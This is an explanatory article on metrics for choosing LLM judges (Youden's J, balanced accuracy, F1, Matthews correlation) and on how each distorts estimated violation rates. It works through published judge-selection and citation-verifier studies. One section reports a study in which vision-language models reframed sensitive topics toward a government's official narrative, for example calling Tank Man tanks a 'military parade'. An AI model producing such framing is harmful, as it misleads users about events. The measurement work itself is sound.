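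Macro-F1 gives the two classes equal weight, but the rarer one usually determines the result. At a 90% pass rate, the lenient and strict judges differ by only 0.016 on pass-F1 but by 0.21 on fail-F1. Lipton and colleagues explain this by the F1 a judge would get by labelling everything positive, which is already high for a common class, leaving little room for improvement, but almost zero for a rare one. Powers objects more fundamentally that averaging the two classes' F1 scores is meaningless, because F1 divides by the average of the real and predicted numbers of positives, so each class's score refers to a population that doesn't exist.

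When there are many labels, researchers also use macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, and maximising it can produce extreme thresholds. Lipton and colleagues trained a system to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms and set each term's threshold to maximise macro-F1. The system had learned almost nothing about some rare terms, so their thresholds ended up close to zero. It tagged 980 articles with "Platypus", more than a third of the test set and almost as many as it tagged with "Adult".

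## What do Youden's J and balanced accuracy measure, and when do they mislead?

Youden's J measures how much of a true gap between two models remains in a judge's reported rates. To see why, we can rewrite the formula for the reported rate so that x appears only once:

q = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · x

The first term is the judge's false-positive rate, and the bracket that multiplies x is J. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the first term is the same for both and disappears when we subtract one reported rate from the other. A true gap of Δx therefore appears as:

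Δq = J · Δx

For the reference judge, J is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, which is why it reported 85% of the true gap between models. A judge with a J of 1 would report the whole gap. The judges that always give the same answer have a J of 0 and report the same rate for every model. A negative J reverses the order of the models. Collot and colleagues point out that the evaluator can fix this by swapping the judge's two labels.

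C. S. Peirce published this score in 1884, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, during the argument about Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley's forecasts had a J of 0.52, while never predicting a tornado would have given a J of 0 (our arithmetic). W. J. Youden proposed the same formula in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, and Powers later called it informedness.

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) explains the last of these names with three students who take a yes/no exam without preparing. They copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the correct answers and guess the rest. Their J scores are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the students guess "yes". By this reading, the reference judge behaves like a student who copied 85% of the correct answers.

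### Why Collot and colleagues recommend it

Collot and colleagues set three requirements for a score that is to choose a judge:

- It should not change with the share of positives in the golden set.
- It should mean the same thing whichever outcome the evaluator calls positive.
- It should reflect how well the judge recognises both classes.

Sensitivity and specificity together meet all three, but one judge may have higher sensitivity and another higher specificity. Collot and colleagues want a single number for choosing between such judges, and J is one.

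For reporting, they prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

Balanced accuracy ranks judges exactly as J does, but guessing scores 0.5 instead of 0. On a golden set with equal numbers of each class, it is the same as ordinary accuracy. The reference judge's balanced accuracy is 0.925. The familiar scale can mislead, because 0.75 sounds respectable but means that the rates measured with the judge differ by only half as much as the true rates.

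J can also be read from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot, which has the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. A judge that guesses falls on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and J is a judge's vertical distance above that line. A judge that answers only yes or no gives a single point, while one that scores each response gives a curve as the evaluator moves the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is a common summary of it. On Collot and colleagues' datasets, J had a correlation of 0.88 with AUC and 0.56 with F1. They advise setting the threshold where J is highest, using labelled data kept separate from the golden set so that the choice of threshold doesn't bias the final test.

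With more than two classes, balanced accuracy is the average recall across the classes. Collot and colleagues say it is still linearly related to an average of J scores, each of which compares one class with all the rest. By our derivation, that average is (n · balanced accuracy − 1) / (n − 1) for n classes, but only if each class's false-positive rate weights all the other classes equally. If the evaluator pools the other classes instead, their proportions in the golden set affect the result again.

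The simple rule for gaps does not carry over either, because a single number may no longer describe how much the judge shrinks a gap. Suppose a judge sorts replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and labels as "refusal" 90% of the real refusals, 40% of the partial answers and 2% of the full ones. If one model refuses 10 points more often than another and gives that many fewer full answers, the measured gap is 8.8 points. If the extra refusals replace partial answers instead, the measured gap is only 5 points.

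### Two judges with the same J can report very different rates

J is useful for comparing rates, because the false-positive rate cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from another. It doesn't cancel in a single measured rate. Suppose one judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, and a second has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. Both have a J of 0.80 and a balanced accuracy of 0.90, but at a true rate of 2%, the measured rate is 16.6% with the first judge and 6.6% with the second.

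The reported rate is a weighted average of the true rate and x*, the rate at which the judge's errors cancel:

q = J · x + (1 − J) · x*

J therefore determines how strongly a judge's estimate is biased towards x*, but not the value of x*. The first judge's x* is 75% and the second's is 25%, so the second is the better choice for a rare behaviour. At a true rate of 80%, the first is better, because it reports 79% while the second reports 69%.

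A score that doesn't change with the share of positives can depend only on sensitivity and specificity. If it also treats the classes symmetrically, it must stay the same when we swap those two values. Any score that meets both requirements will therefore rate these judges as equal. To tell them apart, a score must also use information about whether violations are rare or common in the responses to be counted.

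The level matters to an evaluator who checks a rate against a fixed limit, such as "release only if fewer than 1% of replies break the policy", but not to one who only compares models labelled by the same judge. It also matters when a developer changes judges between model versions. Replacing the first judge with the second would lower every reported violation rate by 10 points, and a reader could mistake the drop for progress.

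A judge with a much lower J can give a better estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. The lenient judge from the discussion of accuracy has a J of only 0.495, but when the true rate was 2%, its estimate was much closer than the reference judge's.

### A higher J does not always make a gap easier to detect

Collot and colleagues write that a judge with a higher J produces "stronger, more reliable signals" when comparing models. The signal is stronger because J · Δx is larger, but whether it is more reliable depends on the chance variation around it.

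If a judge labels n independent responses from a model, the standard deviation of the reported rate is √(q(1 − q)/n). For two models with similar rates and n responses each, the standard deviation of the gap is about √(2q(1 − q)/n). Dividing the expected gap by this gives the signal relative to the noise:

J · Δx · √(n / (2q(1 − q)))

The true gap and the number of responses are the same for every candidate judge, so only J / √(q(1 − q)) depends on the judge. The number of responses needed to detect a given small gap is proportional to q(1 − q) / J².

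False alarms lower J. When the behaviour is rare, they also raise q towards 50%, where a count varies most. The table compares two invented judges at a true rate of 1%.

| | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.845 |
| Reported rate (q) | 10.8% | 1.69% |
| q(1 − q) / J² | 0.151 | 0.035 |

The judge with the higher J needs about 4.3 times as many responses. To detect a difference between true rates of 1% and 2% in 80% of comparisons, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 24,400 responses per model with the first judge and 6,600 with the second. Correct labels would require about 2,300. (The first judge's disadvantage is somewhat smaller here, 3.7 times, because one of the models has a true rate of 2%.)

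The first judge is more efficient when the true rate is above about 28.5%. At 50%, the second needs 23% more responses than the first. So J is a good guide when the behaviour is fairly common, or when the candidates' reported rates are similar and their noise is about the same.

The advice to set the threshold where J is highest has the same problem. Suppose a judge's scores follow bell curves of equal spread for violations and harmless responses, and the average violation scores two standard deviations above the average harmless response. J is highest halfway between the two averages, where the judge catches 84% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses, giving a J of 0.68. With a stricter threshold, 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless average, the judge catches 31% of violations and J falls to 0.30. But it wrongly flags only 0.6% of harmless responses, and at a true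 rate of 1% the evaluator needs about a third as many responses to estimate the rate equally precisely (our arithmetic).

A high J is still useful here. With enough responses, chance variation becomes negligible and any judge with a positive J ranks the models correctly, provided its error rates are the same for all of them. If the error rates differ between models, a larger J helps but a larger sample doesn't. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate is one point higher on one model than on the other. This would cancel a true gap of about 1.25 points if J is 0.80, and about 1.45 points if J is 0.69. However, if a judge wrongly flags only 1% of harmless responses, its false-positive rate has less room to vary between models than if it wrongly flags 10%.

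### Ratios between models depend mainly on false alarms

Readers often want to know whether one model breaks a policy twice as often as another, and J can be a poor guide to choosing a judge for that comparison. A judge that raises no false alarms has a low J if it misses many violations. But if it misses the same share on both models, it still gives the correct ratio of violation rates, because its sensitivity cancels out.

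The table shows what happens to a true ratio of 2 when the true rates are 2% and 4%. The judges are invented.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Reported rates | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 6.7% and 8.4% | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.495 | 1.5% and 2.5% | 1.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 1.1% and 2.1% | 1.91 |

The reference judge has by far the highest J but the worst ratio. However, specificity has to be close enough to 1 that the false-positive rate is small compared with the behaviour's frequency. If the true rates were 0.056% and 0.112%, the judge in the last row would report a ratio of only 1.22 instead of 2, because its 0.1% false-positive rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections.

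Yang, Liu and colleagues rely on this argument in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026). They asked nine models that can read images, seven of them from China, about politically sensitive subjects in Chinese and in English. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of the 21,708 responses advanced the Chinese government's official narrative, for example by calling the tanks in the 1989 Tank Man photograph a "military parade". Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 responses. Claude flagged 18 of the 41 that most of the experts considered state-aligned, and 3 of the other 159.

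From those counts, we calculate that the judge has a J of 0.42 and a balanced accuracy of 0.71, so an evaluator selecting by either score might well have rejected it. Yang and colleagues respond that low sensitivity makes their rates lower bounds but cancels out when the rates are compared. Their judge reported state-aligned framing in 16.0% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of responses to English ones, a ratio of 2.7.

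The argument is sound for the plain ratio of two rates when false alarms are negligible. Yang and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which compare the odds, x / (1 − x) for a rate x, instead of the rates. Their derivation also requires the true rates to be small, and they probably weren't. If the judge caught 44% of cases in both languages and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be about 36% and 13%. The true odds ratio would then be 3.7, compared with 3.1 from the reported rates.

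They also put the false-positive rate at 1.5% or less, but they got this by dividing the three false alarms by all 200 responses. Dividing by the 159 negatives gives 1.9%. A false-positive rate of 1.9% makes little difference to a reported rate of 16%, but it would account for almost half of the 4.0% that the judge's labels gave for the two models from outside China.

The comparison between Chinese and non-Chinese models shows the other weak point. Sensitivity cancels out of the ratio only if it is the same for both groups. Opus flagged state-aligned framing 3.24 times as often for Chinese models as for the others, but the ratio was 1.61 with a second judge, GPT-5.5, and 1.60 with the human labels. In the human-labelled sample, Opus missed all six positives from the non-Chinese models but only 17 of the 35 from the Chinese ones. Yang and colleagues disclose this and treat 3.24 as an upper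 bound. Six positives are not many, but the agreement between the second judge and the human labels makes the smaller ratio more believable.

### With few violations, J itself is uncertain

The expected value of J doesn't depend on how many violations are in the golden set, but its precision does. The standard error of a measured J is:

√(sensitivity · (1 − sensitivity) / positives + specificity · (1 − specificity) / negatives)

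For the reference judge on the original golden set, with 20 violations and 980 harmless responses, the standard error of J is 0.067. This gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.13 either side of 0.85. The 20 violations account for 99% of the variance, so labelling another 10,000 harmless responses would hardly narrow the margin. Accuracy is the wrong thing to measure here, but an evaluator can measure it precisely, with a standard error of only 0.007 on the same set.

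With a golden set this small, you can easily pick the wrong judge. If a second candidate has the same specificity but a sensitivity of 0.80, its true J is lower by 0.10. With 20 violations, it would still get the higher measured J almost one time in five, according to a normal approximation that assumes the two judges' mistakes are independent. In Yang and colleagues' sample, GPT-5.5 caught 19 of the 41 positives and Opus caught 18, a difference too small to justify preferring either.

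Mistakes in the trusted labels also matter more. Changing the judge's result on one of the 20 violations moves J by 0.05, while changing it on one of the 980 harmless responses moves J by 0.001. Collot and colleagues warn that in tasks with many classes, a rare class with few or unreliable labels can make balanced accuracy volatile, and the same happens with two classes when one is rare.

The uncertainty in J is also a poor guide to the uncertainty in a count. For the Melbourne antibody test that Kuh and colleagues studied, sensitivity had a standard error of 2.1 points and specificity only 0.2, so nearly all the uncertainty in J came from sensitivity. But with a true rate of roughly 1.3% in the survey, an error of one standard error in sensitivity would change the expected reported rate by 0.03 points, while an error of one standard error in specificity would change it by 0.21 (our arithmetic).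 Kuh and colleagues give sensitivity and specificity separate probability distributions, based on the calibration counts, and carry both through to the final estimate.

### Matthews correlation includes the noise that J leaves out

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. It takes its name from B. W. Matthews, who used it in 1975 to compare predicted and observed protein structures. The covariance of the two sets of labels is J · x(1 − x), and dividing by their standard deviations gives:

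Matthews correlation = J · √(x(1 − x) / (q(1 − q)))

Chicco and colleagues derive the same relation in a different way. When several judges label the same responses, x(1 − x) is the same for all of them, so ranking them by Matthews correlation is equivalent to ranking them by J / √(q(1 − q)), which determines how easily an evaluator can detect a small gap. To detect the same small gap, an evaluator needs 1/(Matthews correlation)² times as many responses with a judge's labels as with correct labels, which is four times as many for a judge with a correlation of 0.5.

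The table applies this to four of the invented judges. The "Responses needed" column shows how many responses are needed to detect a small gap near the stated true rate, as a multiple of the number needed with correct labels.

| Sensitivity / specificity | J | Matthews at 1% | Responses needed at 1% | Matthews at 50% | Responses needed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 7.7 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
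| 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 15.2 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 / 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 3.5 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 / 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 4.1 | 0.57 | 3.1 |

Matthews correlation ranks the judges in the same order as J at 50% prevalence, but at 1% the two judges with the lowest J have the highest Matthews correlation.

The Matthews correlation can also separate the mirror-image judges that have the same J. At a true rate of 2%, the judge whose estimate is 6.6% has a Matthews correlation of 0.45, and the one whose estimate is 16.6% has 0.30. But the Matthews correlation doesn't measure how close the estimate is to the true rate. At a true rate of 1%, the last judge in the table gives an estimate of almost exactly 1%, while the one above it gives 1.7% and has the higher Matthews correlation.

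### The dispute over Matthews correlation

Chicco and colleagues recommend Matthews correlation as the default score, mainly because it is high only when four rates are all high: sensitivity, specificity, precision and the share of negative labels that are correct. High balanced accuracy guarantees only that sensitivity, specificity and one of the other two rates are high. The remaining rate can still be very low.

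In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labels 90,000 of 100,000 positives and 9 of 10 negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.90. But 10,000 of the 10,009 items it labels negative are actually positive, and its Matthews correlation is 0.027. In another example, positives are rare, sensitivity is 0.99 and specificity is 0.95. J is 0.94, but Matthews correlation is only 0.136 because about 98% of the positive labels are wrong.

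Chicco and colleagues are concerned with people who must act on individual labels, such as a doctor reading a test result, but their examples also matter for estimating rates. The first classifier gives a rate of 90% when the true rate is 99.99%, and the second gives 5.1% when the true rate is 0.1% (our arithmetic). An evaluator who looked only at balanced accuracy would expect both to estimate the rate well.

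Chicco and colleagues' test on real data is less persuasive. They trained four kinds of classifier to recognise colon cancer from gene activity in 62 people. A decision tree ranked first by Matthews correlation, with 0.447 against 0.408 for naïve Bayes, but naïve Bayes ranked first by J, with 0.444 against 0.429. The scores are averages over ten random splits of the data, but each test set held only about 12 people, and they ranked the classifiers without accounting for the resulting uncertainty. The example shows that the two scores can disagree, which the formula already implies, but not which score was right.

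The usual reply is that Matthews correlation changes with the share of positives in the test data, as Chicco and colleagues themselves point out. They imagine two publications that test different classifiers on different datasets. Classifier A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70, and half of its dataset is positive. Classifier B has 0.80 for both, and 5% of its dataset is positive. A's Matthews correlation is 0.4 and B's is 0.3, although B is better on both classes and would score higher than A on either dataset. Chicco and colleagues recommend J for comparisons between datasets. They also observe that the share of positives in a medical dataset is often arbitrary, because it depends on how many healthy people the researchers recruited as controls. They suggest that it may be best to ignore scores that depend on this share when it is arbitrary.

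A lopsided test set can also make a poor classifier look better than it is. In a third example from Chicco and colleagues, all but 11 of 90,011 items are positive, and the classifier correctly labels every positive but only one of the 11 negatives. Its J is 0.09, close to the 0 expected from guessing, while its Matthews correlation is 0.30. A judge with those error rates would report a pass rate of about 95% for a model that passed half of its tasks (our arithmetic).

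These concessions didn't change the general recommendation. Chicco and Jurman had already argued for Matthews correlation over accuracy and F1, and in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they argued for it over the area under the ROC curve too.

For estimating rates, the disagreement depends largely on which responses x comes from. Suppose an evaluator has a golden set of difficult prompts, half of them violations, and wants to compare models on ordinary traffic, where the true rate is about 1%. One judge has sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and a second has sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.99. On the golden set, the first judge has a Matthews correlation of 0.80 and the second has 0.72. J also ranks the first judge higher. On ordinary traffic, their Matthews correlations are 0.26 and 0.53, and the first judge needs more than four times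 as many responses for the same precision.

The evaluator can avoid this by measuring sensitivity and specificity on the golden set but taking q from the responses to be counted. Each candidate judge labels a sample of the traffic, which requires no trusted labels, and the evaluator compares J / √(q(1 − q)) across judges. If the error rates carry over from the golden set to the traffic, this ranks the judges as Matthews correlation would on the traffic, without requiring x. The ranking then depends on the true rate among the responses that the judge will count, as it should, rather than on the rate in the golden set, which reflects how someone collected the examples.

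## What happened when these metrics were used to choose judges?

In a March 2026 paper in the industry track of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Collot and colleagues compared two pairs of real judges on proprietary golden sets, then ran a simulation in which they could check every choice against a known answer. In both real comparisons, one judge has the higher balanced accuracy and the other has the higher accuracy. Collot and colleagues call the first judge the correct choice because its J is higher. They don't test this separately, for example by having both judges rank models whose true rates are known. But they do publish the counts for each judge, so we can calculate the rate each would have reported.

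### Two judges of safety violations

The first golden set had 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety policy. The last three rows of the table are our arithmetic.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 63 | 47 |
| False positives | 133 | 69 |
| True negatives | 784 | 848 |
| False negatives | 20 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
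| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Reported rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |
| Share of a true gap that remains | 61% | 49% |
| Reported ratio when the true ratio is 2 (16.6% and 8.3%) | 1.26 | 1.35 |

Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms. B makes fewer mistakes in total (105 against 153) and scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, while A scores higher only on balanced accuracy.

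B is the better choice for an evaluator who wants to report how often the behaviour occurs. Its reported rate is 3.3 percentage points too high, while A's is 11.3 points too high and more than twice the true rate. If their error rates stayed the same, B's estimate would be closer to the truth at any true rate below about 25%. B also gives a slightly better estimate of the ratio between two models' rates, though neither judge's estimate is close to the true ratio of 2.

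Judges A and B are almost equally good at detecting a gap between two models' rates. A preserves more of the gap, but its reported rates also vary more by chance, and these effects nearly cancel out in the noise formula for comparing two rates. To tell a true rate of 8.3% from one of 10.3% in 80% of comparisons, an evaluator would need about 17,000 responses per model with either judge, compared with about 3,300 if every label were correct. The evaluator would need about 11% more responses with A than with B if the true rates were near 1%, and about 38% more with B than with A if they were near 50%.

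A has the advantage of being less affected than B when a judge's false-positive rate differs between models. If the rate is one point higher on one model than on another, this cancels a true gap of about 1.5 points for A and 1.9 points for B. Collot and colleagues assume that error rates are the same across models, but they call this a limitation because language models may favour responses from related models. They also advise evaluators to check the error rates for each class alongside balanced accuracy. Here, those rates show that A wrongly flags 14.5% of harmless responses, which is a lot when only 8.3% of responses are violations.

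The counts better support their criticism of the other scores. If the two judges kept their error rates but the golden set contained more violations, A would overtake B on F1 once violations passed about 11.5% of the set, on macro-F1 at about 15.5% and on accuracy at about 27%. So an evaluator using F1 would pick B with this golden set and A with one containing 12% violations, even if the traffic to be labelled were the same in both cases. A's lead of 0.12 in J is uncertain because it depends on only 83 violations. The 95% margin of error is about 0.14 if the judges' mistakes are independent, and smaller if they overlap, as they probably do.

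### Two judges of response format

The second golden set tested whether responses followed a required format. It had 200 positives among 1,000 responses, and both judges missed most of the positives.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50 | 40 |
| False positives | 20 | 0 |
| True negatives | 780 | 800 |
| False negatives | 150 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
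| Macro-F1 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Reported rate (true rate 20%) | 7% | 4% |
| Share of a true gap that remains | 22.5% | 20% |
| Reported ratio when the true ratio is 2 (20% and 10%) | 1.47 | 2.00 |

This time B scores better only on accuracy. Collot and colleagues call B overly conservative and A better balanced, but A catches only 5 percentage points more of the positives. A's reported rate of 7% is closer to the true 20% than B's 4%, but neither is a useful estimate.

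B is better for comparing models in two ways. It raised no false alarms, so if its sensitivity is the same on both models, it gets the ratio between their rates right. It also needs fewer responses to detect a small gap, as long as the true rate is below roughly 62%. The gap A reports is an eighth larger than the one B reports, but the variance of A's reported rate is about 70% larger, so A needs about a third more responses.

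The difference in balanced accuracy is also too small to justify choosing A. The two J values differ by 0.025, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.04 if the judges' mistakes are independent. With a different 200 positives, B could easily have scored higher. Measuring a small gap takes six times as many responses even with the better judge for that task as it would with correct labels, and eight times as many with A. The sensible decision would be to rewrite the judge's instructions or try another model.

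### The simulation

In the simulation, Collot and colleagues knew every model's true rate, so they could check whether a judge ranked the models correctly. They repeated the following steps 100,000 times:

1. They created five models, each with a true violation rate drawn at random between 1% and 50%.
2. They created three candidate judges. Each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate were separate random numbers between 0 and 1.
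3. Each judge labelled a sample of responses from every model, and they counted how many of the ten pairs of models its reported rates put in the right order. The judge with the highest share was the best judge for that run.
4. Each judge also labelled a separate golden set. They scored the judges on it by balanced accuracy, macro-F1, accuracy and F1, and each score selected its highest-ranked judge.

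The table shows how often each score selected the best judge. The ranking loss is the average difference between the best judge's share of correctly ordered pairs and the selected judge's share.

| Score used to choose | Selected the best judge | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

A loss of 0.033 is about a third of one pair out of ten, and F1's loss is almost a whole pair. The success rates may slightly understate how well all four scores perform, because with only ten pairs, two judges will often tie for first place, and it is unclear from the description of the simulation whether choosing the other tied judge counts as a success.

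In the table, choosing by accuracy causes about twice as much ranking error as choosing by balanced accuracy, and choosing by F1 causes 2.8 times as much. The accompanying text puts the increase for accuracy and F1 at roughly 30–50%, but only macro-F1, with 48% more error, falls in that range. The appendix describes the same differences as reductions (51% from accuracy to balanced accuracy, for example), which matches the table. The main text therefore understates the result that Collot and colleagues want to show.

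The sample sizes for the table are also inconsistent. The main text gives 200 responses per model and a golden set of 800, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each. Smaller samples leave more of the ranking to chance. The listed defaults also omit the share of violations in the golden set, which affects accuracy and F1. In another test in the appendix, balanced accuracy selected the best judge 2 to 5 percentage points more often than F1 or macro-F1 and at least 10 points more often than accuracy. In the table, its lead is 13.5 points over F1 and 7.7 over accuracy. Balanced accuracy does best in both, but the results disagree on whether accuracy or F1 is the worse choice.

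A larger problem is that the simulation draws each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate independently, so half of the judges have a negative J, meaning they are worse than chance. In one run out of eight, all three candidates are worse than chance. Such a judge reverses the order of the models on average, so a score that selects one gets many pairs of models in the wrong order at once.

Choosing by F1 can fairly easily lead to a judge with a negative J, which is worse than chance. In a golden set with 250 violations among 1,000 responses, one judge might catch 225 violations but wrongly flag 720 harmless responses, giving an F1 of 0.38 and a J of −0.06. Another might catch 60 violations and raise 30 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.35 and a J of 0.20. The first judge has the higher F1, even though it tends to put models in the wrong order. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because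 it is below 0.5 whenever J is negative. But evaluators rarely have to choose between judges like these. All four of the real judges above were better than chance, and a simulation limited to such judges would probably find smaller differences between the scores.

In the test described earlier, accuracy's ranking loss more than doubled on golden sets with few violations. Balanced accuracy had the smallest loss throughout of all the scores tested, and its loss rose only slightly as violations became rarer. Collot and colleagues describe this as a test of rarer behaviours, but they changed only the golden set. The models still had true rates between 1% and 50%, and pairs of models differed by about 16 percentage points on average.

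The simulation therefore supports one part of the case for balanced accuracy, that it is a safer way to choose a judge when the golden set is lopsided. It doesn't test J where it is most likely to mislead, when all the models have true rates near 1% and differ by a percentage point or less. Only about 8% of the simulated models had a true rate below 5%, so such comparisons hardly affected the averages.

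Two further tests varied the sample sizes from 25 to 51,000. More labels in the golden set helped every score at first, but the improvement largely stopped after 1,000 to 2,000 labels. Collot and colleagues conclude that beyond this point, the choice of score matters more than extra labels. This probably doesn't hold for very rare behaviours, since a golden set of 2,000 labels with 0.5% violations contains only about ten violations.

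### Eight judges of citations

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, shows how far judges with similar F1 scores can disagree on a rate. The researchers tested eight language models as judges of the citations in long research reports. They generated reports on 25 topics, from penguins to cryptocurrency regulation, then inserted errors into roughly 60% of the claims. Some edits changed a date or reversed cause and effect, and others attached a link to an irrelevant page.

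The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a cited source. For each pair, a judge decided whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. For example, one edited claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so the correct answers are "pass" for relevance and "fail" for support. Six language models produced the first set of trusted labels. A human reviewer checked every label and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed.

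The true pass rates were 79.3% for relevance and 18.4% for support. Leung and colleagues report F1, with "pass" as the positive class, and Cohen's kappa for every judge. They also calculate pass-rate drift, which is the judge's pass rate minus the true one (q − x in the symbols used here). They plot the error rates and drift for each judge but give only some of the numbers in the text. We can recover the rest, because F1, kappa and the true rate together determine the reported rate:

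q = x · (F1 − kappa) / (2x · (1 − kappa) − (F1 − kappa))

The published scores are rounded, so we looked for whole-number counts that reproduce both. These counts match the figures that Leung and colleagues give, including pass rates for relevance between 42.9% and 72.0%. The F1 scores in the table are theirs, except in the last row. We calculated all the other figures. BA stands for balanced accuracy.

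| Judge | Relevance F1 | Relevance BA | Reported pass rate (true 79.3%) | Support F1 | Support BA | Reported pass rate (true 18.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.87 | 70.7% | 0.710 | 0.81 | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.81 | 72.0% | 0.671 | 0.84 | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.86 | 62.8% | 0.750 | 0.82 | 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.85 | 60.7% | 0.649 | 0.75 | 11.7% |
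| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.82 | 58.2% | 0.724 | 0.86 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.82 | 56.9% | 0.670 | 0.76 | 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.76 | 50.0% | 0.708 | 0.85 | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.77 | 42.9% | 0.726 | 0.80 | 13.8% |
| Always passes | 0.885 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.311 | 0.50 | 100% |

On relevance, a judge that passed every pair without reading it would have an F1 of 0.885, using the formula 2x / (1 + x), where x is the share of pairs that should pass. It would rank third, ahead of six of the eight language models, but its kappa would be 0. Leung and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare judges by cost, because they average the F1 scores for passes and failures, but their main results table gives only F1 for passes and kappa.

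Among the eight real judges, F1 is a fairly good guide to how accurately a judge counts relevant sources. All eight are too strict, so a judge that passes more sources usually has both a higher F1 and a more accurate count. Leung and colleagues note that the judges seldom accept irrelevant sources but often reject relevant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most extreme example. By our calculation, it passed only one of the 129 irrelevant sources but rejected 228 of the 495 relevant ones, so its pass rate was 36 percentage points too low.

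On support, the judges err in both directions, and F1 is no longer a useful guide. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost identical F1 scores, 0.671 and 0.670, but the first gives a pass rate of 26.4% and the second 11.7%. If a developer switched judges between two versions of a research assistant, the share of supported citations would appear to more than double, or to fall by more than half, even if the true share had stayed the same.

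The best judge on support depends on what the evaluator wants to know. GPT-5-mini, fourth by F1, gives the closest count. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has the highest balanced accuracy and preserves 71% of a true gap, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Opus ranks first by F1 and is also the best at detecting small gaps. It would need about 13% fewer responses than Flash Lite to detect one, because it raises far fewer false alarms. These differences are all small given that only 115 pairs truly passed, and Leung and colleagues say the judges' F1 scores on support are statistically indistinguishable.

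On support, GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and Flash Lite each make more than twice as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections, which pushes their reported pass rates above the true one. Leung and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main failure on support is rejecting good citations, not accepting bad ones. The error rates are consistent with that conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini, the least strict judge, rejects 18% of supported claims and accepts about 14% of unsupported ones. But unsupported claims outnumber supported ones by more than four to one, so it makes 21 wrong rejections and 71 wrong acceptances. The conclusion suits the study's purpose of finding judges that can supply rewards when training a model to cite sources, but someone estimating a pass rate would need to worry about the wrong acceptances.

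The trusted labels may also favour the two judges that ranked first by F1, GPT-5-mini for relevance and Opus 4.6 for support, because both were among the six models that produced the labels. Leung and colleagues reply that the 378 decisions settled by a person allow a fairer comparison. On those, GPT-5-mini still had the highest F1 for relevance, but Opus scored 0.672 for support, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.780. The study covers only one report with planted errors, so its pass rates don't describe ordinary citations.

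### When more than one label is defensible

Much of the disagreement about relevance came from the wording of the question. The judges were asked whether the source was on the same topic as the claim and also whether it provided "supporting information" for it. A textbook that contradicts a claim is on topic but doesn't support it. Of the 378 disputed decisions, 263 were about relevance, and these most often involved sources on the right topic that contradicted the claim. If Sonnet took the instructions to require support, some of its 228 rejections were defensible.

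*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Whether a comment is toxic, for instance, may depend on the cultural context, and a careful rater may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Most labelling tasks force the rater to choose one, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. They compare it with asking for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable.

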